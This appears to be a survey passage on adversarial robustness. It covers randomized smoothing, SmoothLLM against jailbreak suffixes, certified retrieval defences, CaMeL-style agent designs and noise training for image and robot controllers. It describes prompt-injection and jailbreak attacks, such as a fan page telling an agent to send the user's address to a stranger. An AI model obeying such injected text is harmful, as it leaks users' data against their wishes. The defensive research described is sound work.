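The inner loop works for images because a program can change a pixel's brightness slightly, say from 120 to 122, and the gradient gives the direction of the change. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and no token is halfway between "album" and "sheep". Attack programs therefore use gradients to estimate which replacements might work. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) traces this approach from HotFlip, a 2018 attack on text classifiers, to Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a 2023 method for building prompts that steer a language model.

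Gradients are less effective with text than with images, and *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models, adds that the search space is too vast to explore. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token passage has about 10⁹⁴ possible forms. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise treats the search over discrete tokens as a central difficulty. The older problems also remain. *PRM-Free Security Alignment of Large Models via Red Teaming and Adversarial Training* (2025) lists computing time, reduced usefulness and the loss of things the model had already learned.

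Researchers also disagree on what counts as a small change to a text. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) trains an attacking program with two rewards, one for fooling the target model and one for keeping the meaning similar. A separate model scores the similarity and the researcher chooses how much weight that score gets, so changing either the model or the weight would change Δ. Other attacks may replace a word only with one that has a similar vector, but *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites several studies in which such swaps still altered the meaning.

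A change can also alter the right answer. Changing one letter turns "cat" into "car", whereas moving each pixel in a photo of a cat by 8 levels still leaves a photo of a cat. An image generator given the changed word is right to draw a car. *Robustness in Both Domains* deals with this by forbidding changes that create new English words. The problem is worse when the answer depends on evidence. If the search may edit the passage that names the Pink Floyd album, it will soon find that replacing *The Dark Side of the Moon* with *Wish You Were Here* raises the loss. Training the model to give the original answer anyway would teach it to ignore the evidence.

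A developer can avoid part of this by letting the search add a passage without changing the question or the evidence. The developer then doesn't have to measure similarity, and if the added passage contains only a command, the right answer stays the same. A passage with a false album title is harder to handle, because the model needs some basis for choosing one passage over the other.

The size of the search space is a problem in every case, because a search that finds no successful attack may mean either that the model is robust or only that the search was too weak. Adversarial training against prompt injection has the same limitation, since the model can learn only from attacks that the developer's search finds.

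## The case for protection that does not rest on training alone

Neither worst-case training nor passing a test proves that a model is robust. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. Researchers had proved some small networks robust, but their methods didn't extend to networks large enough for ImageNet. Supporters of the third view conclude that a guarantee has to come from how a system uses the model. If the system limits how far any hostile input can affect the result, the developer doesn't have to predict what the input will be.

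### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing gives this kind of guarantee for images:

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh random noise to each. The noise follows a bell curve, and its standard deviation, σ, is the noise level.
2. Have the network classify every copy.
3. Return the class with the most votes, or abstain if its lead could be due to chance.

The vote also shows how much an attacker would have to change the image to change the result. If the winning class gets a share p of the votes, the result stays the same for every change smaller than the certified radius R:

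> R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which turns a share into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for a share of 50% and about 1.28 for 90%. With a noise level of 0.5 and a share of 90%, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. An attacker limited to a change of size 0.64 could change one value by about 163 brightness levels out of 255, or a thousand values by about 5 levels each.

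The guarantee works because the noisy copies of an altered image overlap heavily with those of the original. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst way a network could behave where the copies don't overlap. If the winning label starts with 90% of the vote, a change of size 0.3 can reduce its share to 75% at worst, and a change of 0.64 can reduce it to 50%, where the guarantee ends. The proof holds for any network and covers every attack within the radius, even by someone who knows exactly how the defence works.

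Nobody can calculate the share exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies per image and used a cautious lower bound. This left at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Certifying each ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, though the system then abstained on 12% of images.

### What noise training adds to the vote

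The formula holds for any network, but it is useful only if the network can recognise the noisy copies. A network trained only on clean photographs may fail to do so, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noise of the same strength as in the vote. This noise is far stronger than the attacks it protects against. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a noise level of 0.5 typically produces a total change of about 194, which is about 300 times the certified radius of 0.64. Noise training alone gave no protection against searched attacks in the CIFAR-10 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, but in Cohen's method it keeps the network accurate enough for the vote to provide a guarantee.

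Stronger noise made larger radii possible on ImageNet but lowered accuracy. The table lists each noise level with the sizes of change for which it worked best:

| Noise level | Correct with no attack | Correct and certified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% for changes up to 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% for changes up to 1.0, and 19% up to 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% for changes up to 3.0 |

Voting can also depend on worst-case training. In *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers*, von Oswald, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) gave small transformers a random seed and a list of items to remember, with too little memory for all of them. A model that always keeps the same items fails on questions about the others, but one that uses the seed to choose which items to keep has some chance on every question, and a vote over many seeds raises that chance. The models ignored the seed when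 trained to minimise the average loss, and used it only when the training objective gave far more weight to the inputs with the highest losses. With this weighting, voting recovered almost every item, even on the hardest inputs, provided the adversary couldn't control the seed.

### Voting over altered text

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea to jailbreaks. The system makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, a program classifies each answer as a jailbreak or not, and the system returns an answer from whichever group is larger. It was designed mainly to stop Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that adds a string of near-gibberish to a harmful request. Without the defense, the attack succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2. With more than six copies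 and random character swaps, both rates fell below 1%.

A vote magnifies whatever tendency the individual copies have. Suppose each altered copy independently resists the attack with probability α, and the system makes ten copies and resolves ties in favour of safety. The system then resists 83% of the time if α is 0.6 and more than 99.9% of the time if α is 0.9. If α is only 0.4, the vote lowers resistance to 37%.

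Robey and colleagues guarantee a high α by assuming that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this rarely holds. In their fitted curves for Llama 2, the attack success rate falls quickly as more characters change, but levels off at 1.3% in one case and 4.3% in another. They offer a weaker guarantee that allows a small fraction of attacks to succeed, but a developer has to estimate that fraction from known attacks, so unforeseen attacks are again a problem. An adaptive attack that Robey and colleagues tried was no stronger than the ordinary one.

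Each extra copy also requires another call to the model. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Against PAIR, an attack that uses prompts written in ordinary language, the defence only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. This matters for prompt injection because "send the user's email address to this account" is still clear with two typos.

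Methods that delete words can give a guarantee without assuming that attacks are fragile. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, make many copies of a text, delete words at random from each, and take a vote on its category, such as politics or sport. Suppose the system deletes each word with probability 0.9, the right category gets 95% of the vote, and an attacker inserts r words. All the inserted words disappear from a copy with probability 0.9ʳ, and that copy then looks just like a copy of the original. The right category therefore keeps at least this share:

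> 0.95 × 0.9ʳ

The share stays above one half for up to six inserted words, fewer than most malicious instructions contain. Deleting 99% of the words would extend the guarantee to 63 inserted words, but few texts are recognisable from one word in a hundred. Huang and colleagues improve this trade-off by deleting more from long texts, which can lose more words and still be recognisable.

*CluCERT* (2025) masks words and substitutes similar ones, so that its copies still read as plausible sentences. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide random words in prompts and fine-tune the model on the results, for the same reason that Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images. Their theorem assumes a smaller lead in the vote than their proof requires, so the guarantees they report are unreliable, but the training idea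 is sound.

All these methods certify a choice from a short list, such as a topic or "harmful" versus "harmless". *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) identifies this as a basic obstacle to certifying generative models, because they produce sequences of words and two correct answers may have hardly any words in common.

### Answering from each passage separately

A retrieval-augmented generation system can vote over whole passages rather than words. An attacker can then fill a passage with any text of any length but still controls only one vote per passage. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which is built on this principle. RobustRAG fetches ten passages by default and has the model answer the question from each one separately.

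For multiple-choice questions, the system counts the answers. If one option leads by more than the number of passages the attacker can add, the attacker can't change the result. Free text is harder, because "The Dark Side of the Moon" and "It's on Dark Side" are the same answer. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again. If all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword has to appear in at least two answers, so one hostile passage can't add a keyword by itself. Another version combines the model's predictions for the next word at each step.

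Xiang and colleagues tested their defence on two models of about seven billion parameters, using 100 questions from each question set. Against an attacker who controlled one passage in ten and knew everything about the system, the defence guaranteed correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions. Actual attacks did less damage than these guarantees allow. Their success rates exceeded 90% in some tests without the defence and fell to 15% or less with it. The defended system took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval. Without an attack, it answered about as well in most tests, though one version lost 7 points on one question set.

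The guarantee requires useful passages to outnumber hostile ones. In the Pink Floyd example, only one passage named the right album, so one false passage would produce a tie. Questions that need facts from several passages are also a problem, because no single passage contains the answer. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones.

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) object in *ReliabilityRAG* that reducing answers to keywords or word probabilities discards too much information. Their system also answers from each passage separately, but uses a second model to find contradictory pairs of answers. It picks the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, breaks ties in favour of passages that the search engine ranked higher, and gives the model the full text of that group. They prove that the chance of choosing a hostile passage approaches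 zero as the number of passages grows, if the attacker controls at most a fifth of them and the second model makes few enough mistakes.

That last condition is hard to meet. With eight honest passages, the second model must wrongly label fewer than one in sixteen pairs of honest answers as contradictory. The model that Shen and colleagues use is wrong on about 9% of a standard test and 30% of a deliberately difficult one, although those tests don't measure exactly what the theorem requires. A hostile passage can also get through the filter if the answer it produces doesn't contradict any of the others.

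*PRA-RAG* (2026) combines passages by comparing vectors that represent their content, and proves a limit on how much hostile passages can change the meaning of the result. In one test with a seven-billion-parameter model, attacks succeeded only 1% of the time, but the model answered 62% of questions correctly. Limiting an attacker's influence doesn't ensure that the other passages contain enough information to answer the question.

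### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

An agent that sends emails or runs code needs protection for its actions as well as its answers. Developers can train a model to treat marked text as data rather than instructions, but this works only if the model behaves as trained. System-level designs instead use ordinary software to keep data and instructions separate.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes an influential example called CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the album with "Time" on it and email the title to a friend. One model, the planner, receives only this request and writes a short program that searches the web, extracts an album title and sends it to the friend. A second model reads the web pages, but it has no tools and can only fill in the title. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from.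 If a fan page contains an instruction to send the user's address to a stranger, only the second model reads it, and that model can't add a step to the plan.

The interpreter can also check a rule before each action. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a formal guarantee that, with such checks, changes to data labelled untrusted can't affect any value the system accepts as trusted. The guarantee doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker's text is or how many attacks the model saw in training.

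This kind of protection limits what untrusted text can influence, but it doesn't check whether the text is true. If the fan page wrongly lists "Time" as a track on *Wish You Were Here*, the second model may return that title, and the planner's program will send it to the friend. A strict rule that every email must have a trusted subject and body would block the false title, but it would also block the true one, because both come from the web.

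### The cost to usefulness

A fixed plan also fails when the agent needs to learn from what it finds. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives debugging as an example, since nobody can list every error in advance. An agent that can't revise its plan may repeat the same failed step indefinitely. The paper argues that general-purpose agents must be able to replan, but untrusted text can influence what the agent does each time it revises its plan.

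Some tasks require an agent to follow instructions it finds while working, such as those in a configuration file. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), 34 of 41 published defences can't handle tasks of this kind. Common tests may not reveal this problem. *AgentDyn* (2026) found that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, require an agent to change its plan as it goes.

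The cost is visible even so. In *AutoDojo* (2026), CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, and it also reduced performance without an attack more than any other defence on four of the five models tested. *CapLite* (2026) compared five system-level defences on 15 small models, with 13,935 attacked tasks:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Token use relative to CapLite |
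| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CapLite | 0 | 29.0% | 1 |
| CaMeL | 20 | about the same | 5.5 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 34.9% | 1.6 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 35.7% | 3.5 |
| Progent | 676 | 40.6% | 3.7 |

The defences that let agents complete more tasks also let more attacks through. An agent can get a perfect security score by doing very little. DRIFT stopped every attack on only four of the models, and with those models the agents completed fewer than 10% of the attacked tasks.

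These designs are hard to compare with trained defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) explains that a fixed plan makes the attack irrelevant in some benchmark tasks and keeps the agent from getting information it needs in others. A fair comparison would use tasks that an agent can complete only by acting on untrusted text, and would check whether the agent used that text as information or obeyed the attacker's instructions.

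## Does resistance to random noise carry over to worst cases?

Wide random variation can protect a language model from attackers only if resistance to random disturbances carries over to disturbances an attacker chooses. In the 2014 experiment on handwritten digits, resistance hardly carried over, though the noise was no stronger than the attack. For image classifiers, fairly simple geometry gives a formula for how much resistance should carry over. There is no such formula for robots, but researchers have trained programs to knock them over and compared the results with those of random pushes.

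### The geometry of a flat boundary

An image with d pixel values is a point in a space of d dimensions. A classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each class, and a disturbance fools it by moving the image across a boundary into a wrong region. If the boundary near an image is flat, as it is for a linear classifier, the attacker's shortest route to it is a perpendicular line, whose length we call D.

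Random noise moves the image much further, but mostly sideways. If every pixel value receives bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ, the movement towards the boundary is a single random number, also with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The network makes a mistake when that number exceeds D. Its error rate in noise, μ, therefore fixes the distance to the nearest error:

> D = σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

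Ford, Gilmer and colleagues used this formula in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) to ask whether the errors that attackers find are surprisingly close to the original input. The right-hand side gives the actual distance to the boundary for a single network with a flat boundary. The same expression is the certified radius in randomized smoothing, where it guarantees the result of a vote.

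A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values between 0 and 1. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each value, a typical noise vector has a length of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 38.8. If the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, the nearest error is only 2.33 standard deviations, or about 0.23, from the original photograph.

| Noisy copies misclassified | Distance to the nearest error | Length of typical noise compared with that distance |
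| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.13 | 303 times |
| 1% | 0.23 | 167 times |
| 0.01% | 0.37 | 104 times |
| One in a million | 0.48 | 82 times |

A change of length 0.23 is equivalent to shifting about 3,500 of the 150,528 values by one brightness level out of 255. The noise is much larger, shifting each value by about 20 levels on average. Yet even for a network that handles 99% of the noisy copies correctly, some change of length 0.23 causes an error.

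Cutting the error rate under random noise from 1% to 0.01% is a hundredfold improvement, but it increases the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.37. The tails of a bell curve thin out so quickly that a small increase in distance greatly reduces the error rate.

### Real networks

The boundaries of real networks bend, but Fawzi and colleagues proved that a similar relation holds if they don't bend too sharply. To cause an error, a change to an image in a random direction typically has to be about √d times as large as the smallest change that would cause one. For the photograph above, √d is 388. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, including noise that affects only some of the pixels and noise that is correlated between pixels.

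Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can choose the worst disturbance only within a random set of m of the d possible directions. This attacker needs a disturbance about √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker's. An attacker who controls 1% of the directions needs one 10 times as long, so a mostly random disturbance may still fool the network while being too small to notice. The team tested the formula on four networks, with m ranging from 1% of the directions to all of them, and the measured distances were on average within 10% of the prediction. They also hid faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in a photograph. People couldn't see the difference, but the network classified the result as a pineapple.

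Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula. For each test image, they measured the noise level at which a network had a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error. Most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fell close to the predicted line. In one example, an ImageNet network mistook a panda for a miniature poodle in 0.1% of copies with noise of 0.08. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. Searching for any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, where the network labeled the panda an indri, a kind of lemur. An estimate based on one kind of mistake can therefore greatly overstate the distance to the nearest error.

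### Boundaries of any shape

A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers boundaries of every shape, however sharply they bend. It concerns the distance from a noisy copy of an image to the nearest error. If the network misclassifies less than half of the noisy copies, then:

> median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

The two sides are equal when the boundary is flat, so for a given error rate, no other shape can keep errors further from the typical noisy copy. If a network gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at a noise level of 0.1, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error. Ford and colleagues measured these distances for five networks and found them already close to the theoretical maximum. A network can therefore become much more robust on noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise.

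The theorem doesn't limit the distance from the clean image, so a network could be robust around clean images and still do badly in noise. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained on worst cases comes close to this. It resists small changes to clean digits, but in noise of 0.3 it classified 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut that MNIST allows, which is to treat every pixel as black or white. This cancels small changes to the pixels but not large ones.

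### A link with a poor exchange rate

The two kinds of robustness are linked. If random noise causes errors, there are usually errors even closer to the original image that an attacker could find. Ford and colleagues used this link as an easy test of defences. They measured the accuracy in random noise of several published ImageNet defences that stronger attacks had already broken, and none was more accurate than an undefended network. The same test would have given the inventors of those defences good reason to doubt their results.

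Improving resistance to noise nevertheless adds little resistance to attacks. The attack that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 could change each of an image's 3,072 values by 8 brightness levels, which allows a total length of 1.74. A network with a flat boundary would have its nearest error that far away only if it misclassified no more than about one in 10⁶⁷ copies with noise of 0.1. Nobody could sample enough copies to train to that standard, or even to check it. Noise training probably moves errors farther away, but not far enough to withstand a strong attack. This would explain why Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved robustness to small attacks, while noise-trained networks in the PRBench comparison scored 0% under AutoAttack.

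Stronger noise looks more promising in the formula, because D is proportional to σ. A network that kept its error rate at 1% while the noise became four times as strong would have its nearest error four times as far away. But the error rate doesn't stay at 1%. Ford and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of noise and tested each in the noise it had trained on:

| Noise level | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
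| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

At a noise level of 0.15, the network learned to classify noisy versions of its training images almost perfectly, but it got more than a fifth of new noisy images wrong. Too little noise in training doesn't fully explain these errors, because the network failed to generalise even to the kind of noise it was trained on. Errors were also spread across many images rather than confined to a few difficult ones. With a network trained and tested at a noise level of 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand.

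### From worst cases to ordinary noise

By the same relationship, training that pushes errors even slightly further away should help a great deal with random noise. In the worked example, doubling the distance to the nearest error from 0.23 to 0.47 would reduce the error rate in noise from 1% to less than two in a million.

Kireev and colleagues found a similar effect with natural defects such as blur and snow. Adversarial training against changes of length 0.1 raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on defective images from 74.6% to 83.4%, although the defects were typically about ten times as large as the changes in training. It lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.1% to 93.6%. The gain depended on weak attacks. When each pixel could change by up to one brightness level, accuracy on defective images was 82.7%, but with the usual limit of 8 levels it fell to 73.8%, slightly worse than with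 no adversarial training.

The benefit was also much smaller on larger photographs. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the same method raised accuracy on defective images only from 47.5% to 48.4%. Training with random noise on half the images reached 55.2%, though it had an advantage because random noise was one of the defects in the test. Both kinds of training lowered accuracy on some defects. On images with severely reduced contrast, Ford and colleagues measured 85.7% accuracy for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 55.3% for an adversarially trained one and 19.4% for one trained on noise of up to 0.1. A change in contrast has little in common with bell-curve noise or small pixel attacks, which are closely related to each other.

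### Noise with a better aim

If most random noise is wasted because it moves the image sideways, an engineer could try to aim the noise in more useful directions. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tried this in a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. They recorded how modifying the pictures, for example with an attack or a rotation, changed the activity of an early layer. They then added random noise to that layer, strongest in the directions that the modification had changed most, and retrained the later layers on unmodified pictures. For comparison, they used noise of the same overall strength with no preferred direction.

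| Modification | Aimed noise | Noise in all directions | No noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoPGD, an attack that uses the network's gradients | 33% | 4% | 0% |
| Square, an attack that doesn't | 75% | 59% | 6% |
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 30% |
| Rotation | 63% | 30% | 28% |

The accuracy figures show that the direction of the noise can matter more than its presence, and that how much resistance carries over depends on the attack. Noise in all directions helped considerably against the attack that had no access to the network's gradients, but hardly at all against the one that did.

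Aiming the noise requires some idea of what the network will face, because noise aimed at one natural modification mostly gave little or no protection against others. Noise aimed at rotation, for example, left the network vulnerable to blur. But noise aimed at one gradient-based attack worked about equally well against the others. Preble and colleagues could also choose the noise's directions from the network's response to ordinary random pixel noise, without running an attack. Against AutoPGD, this gave 69% accuracy at a low attack strength and 33% at a high one, compared with 72% and 25% for noise aimed at AutoPGD itself.

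That suggests random disturbances can reveal some of the directions an attacker will use. But in another comparison, at moderate attack strength, adversarial training reached 74% accuracy, while aimed noise reached 57%. Stronger noise also lowered accuracy on clean pictures. Preble and colleagues describe their method as a proof of concept, and their main experiments used a very small network.

### Knocking over a walking robot

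Domain randomization has a much better record than pixel noise, so robots are a fairer test of whether resistance to random noise carries over to worst cases. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, by training a second neural network as an adversary. At every moment, the adversary received the same information as the controller and chose a disturbance within fixed limits. It was rewarded mainly for making the robot fall.

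Their first target was a simple controller for walking forwards on flat ground in simulation. The team pushed the robot in four random ways, including with the maximum force in random directions, and it didn't fall once in 1,000 trials. The adversary had the same limit of 100 newtons along each axis, but it made the robot fall every time by choosing the direction and timing of its pushes. Only three of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics toppled the robot when given five minutes each with a joystick.

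Shi and colleagues had trained that controller without random pushes, so they trained another with random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. An adversary with the same maximum force still knocked this robot over, but it needed more force than it did against a controller trained without random pushes. Training with random pushes therefore gave the robot some protection against chosen ones, and further training against the adversary gave it more.

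The team also attacked a controller from the winning entry in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US government competition for robots in tunnels and caves. The controller had rarely failed in the field. The adversary could send speed commands of up to half a metre per second and distort the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3 degrees. The real robot lost its balance on flat ground. These conditions were plausible, since the orientation estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees in ordinary indoor walking. In simulation, any two of three attacks (false commands, false orientation readings and small pushes to the feet) made the robot fall, but none did so alone.

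Shi and colleagues retrained the robot, replacing the usual random disturbances with the adversary's in 5% of cases. New adversaries then failed to topple it, even when they could distort its orientation by 5 degrees, and it followed commands about as accurately as before. The researchers point out that their method isn't guaranteed to find every weakness.

Another of their experiments shows how a weakness can survive a round of retraining. They trained a robot's controller with random pushes from the front and back but none from the side. The first adversary learned to push the robot over from the left. After retraining, the robot withstood those pushes, but a second adversary toppled it from the right. A second round of retraining fixed that too, and was enough because there were only two sides to defend.

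### An opponent that wins by lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, studied an attacker who can't tamper with the victim's sensors or add forces to its body. They used simulated games between two humanoid robots. In one, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained against many earlier versions of its opponent, which exposed it to a range of behaviour. Against a normal blocker, it lost 47% of games.

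The researchers kept the runner fixed and trained a new blocker against it, with less than 3% as much training as the runner had received. The new blocker won 86% of games without standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the sight of it made the runner stumble. A blocker that moved at random and one that didn't move each won less than 1% of games, although their behaviour was also unlike anything in the runner's training. The runner could thus cope with unfamiliar behaviour that hadn't been selected to defeat it.

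When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against the same adversary. But it became worse against a normal blocker, which now won 78% of games. The runner had been using the blocker's position, which helped against normal opponents but which an attacker could manipulate.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's success rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner could no longer play well against a normal blocker. Mixing both opponents in training reduced this problem without removing it. Retraining did remove the original weakness, but the team then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners and found another. The new adversaries won at least as often as the original had, by lying where the runner would trip over them. Shi and colleagues had more success with retraining, perhaps partly because their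 adversaries had to stay within narrow limits on force and sensor error, while a humanoid opponent can behave in many more ways.

Other work on learned controllers shows a similar imbalance. Kos and Song (2017) found in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* that deliberately chosen disturbances were about ten times as effective as random noise against game-playing programs. Robustness again carries over better from adversarial training to random noise. When strong random noise disrupted a two-legged robot's speed commands in *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), a controller trained against an adversary succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 12% for one without adversarial training.

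The adversary still needs careful design. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, argue that constant attacks teach a robot to move too cautiously without removing its weaknesses. They penalize the adversary for each attack, so it learns to wait for the few moments when the robot is most vulnerable.

### What carries over to text

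Neither the distances nor the factor of √d applies to text. The formulas depend on noise that spreads evenly in every direction around an image, and a random article on sheep farming has no comparable relation to a question about Pink Floyd. If random passages cause a model to name the wrong album 1% of the time, that rate can't be used to calculate how many words an attacker would need.

The gap between random and chosen disturbances doesn't depend on that geometry. It also appeared with the walking robot, where the adversary chose a sequence of pushes, and in the humanoid game, where the adversary chose how to behave. The game is probably the closest comparison with prompt injection. The adversary couldn't alter the runner's program or sensors, just as someone who writes a web page can't alter the model or the user's question. Both can only present something for the victim to observe, and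 both can keep trying until something works.

Tests with random distractors are therefore useful for exposing weak models, but passing one is poor evidence that a model can resist an adversary. If a model answers correctly with 1,000 random passages, its failure rate on such passages is probably below 0.3%. But the simple walking controller passed a test of the same length and then fell every time the adversary attacked it. A failure is more informative because an attacker can look for the passage that caused it and reuse it.

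The best remaining argument for random variation is the runner that couldn't see its opponent. It had never trained against the adversary, yet it was safe because it no longer depended on anything the adversary controlled, much like Jakobi's controller under the flashing lamps. But not seeing the opponent also deprived it of useful information. Distractor training would have to teach a language model to use the facts in a passage while ignoring the commands, including commands unlike any in its training.

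## Does noise stronger than reality help or hurt?

OpenAI's robot hand did best after training with the widest ranges of random variation, but experiments that vary only the amount of noise have given less consistent results. In one of the earliest, training with noise at twice the real level worked hardly better than training with none.

### Double noise on a small robot

In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) evolved neural-network controllers for the Khepera, a small wheeled robot. They built a simulation from measurements of the real robot's sensors and motors, including how much these fluctuated. They then evolved controllers in the simulation for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp, with three levels of noise: none, the measured level, and double that level. They ran the evolution five times for each combination of task and noise level, 30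 runs in all.

The researchers judged every controller by eye. They gave it one mark out of ten for how well it behaved in simulation and another for how closely the real robot reproduced that behaviour. These are the averages:

| Task | Simulated noise | Quality of behaviour | Match with the real robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
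| | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Approaching a lamp | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Measured noise scored best throughout. Double noise did slightly better than no noise at avoiding obstacles and slightly worse at approaching the lamp. These small differences mean little, because each row has only five controllers and the marks are subjective. Double noise came last on the lamp task because one controller scored 2 for its match. Without that controller, the average match for double noise would have been 6.25, higher than for no noise.

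That controller had come to depend on the noise. It used two light sensors, each of which drove the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, the light only just reached both sensors, and without the added noise the network never got a usable signal from both at once. In the simulation, the doubled noise sometimes pushed both readings high enough to move the robot forward. The real sensors fluctuated too little for this, so the real robot jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and occasionally backed away into the wall behind it.

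Too little noise led controllers to depend on its absence instead. One controller evolved without noise circled its simulated arena by always turning exactly ninety degrees. The real robot never turned in quite the same way twice, so it drifted off this course and hit objects on its blind side.

Heavy noise also made it harder to tell good controllers from bad ones. The program scored each controller on only two trials, and with doubled noise the same controller could score very differently from one evaluation to the next. More trials would have helped but lengthened the runs. Part of the case against doubled noise therefore applies only when trials are limited.

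### Too much or too little

Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, summed up this experiment and an earlier one by advising that simulated noise should match the real level but that, if it can't, too much is better than too little, because learning algorithms exploit regularities that exist only in the simulation. The 1995 marks support matching the real level much better than they support preferring too much noise to too little.

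Meeden's own results also favoured the lower noise level. A Khepera robot had to keep facing a lamp while a program knocked it off course every fifth step. Meeden evolved controllers in simulation with 5% or 10% noise, continued their evolution on the real robot, then tested them. Because real light sensors often fluctuate together, Meeden also compared independent noise for each sensor with noise partly shared between sensors.

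With partly shared noise, the final scores (out of 1) were 0.795 at the 5% level and 0.770 at 10%. With independent noise, they were 0.763 and 0.757. Of these differences, Meeden reports only the one between shared and independent noise at 5% as statistically significant. Shared noise at 10% did about as well as independent noise at 5%, so the kind of noise seems to have mattered at least as much as the amount.

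Heavy noise had a different benefit in Seth's *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity*. A simulated Khepera robot with a limited battery earned points for moving fast and staying away from walls, and it could recharge in a corner marked by a lamp and black paint on the floor. Controllers that evolved with almost no noise drove straight and turned when they met a wall, which happened to take them past the charger often enough. Controllers that evolved with heavy noise also used the lamp and the battery level, and they began to circle as if looking for the lamp when Seth removed it. When the walls were removed instead, the heavy-noise controller tested still reached the charger fairly often, while the low-noise one reached it once.

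Heavy noise made the simple strategy unreliable, so evolution found a better one more quickly. Only the controllers evolved in the noisy simulation worked well on the real robot. But Seth compared heavy noise with almost none, and left a comparison of two substantial noise levels to future work. The experiment is good evidence that noise helps, but it doesn't show that noise stronger than reality works better than noise that matches it.

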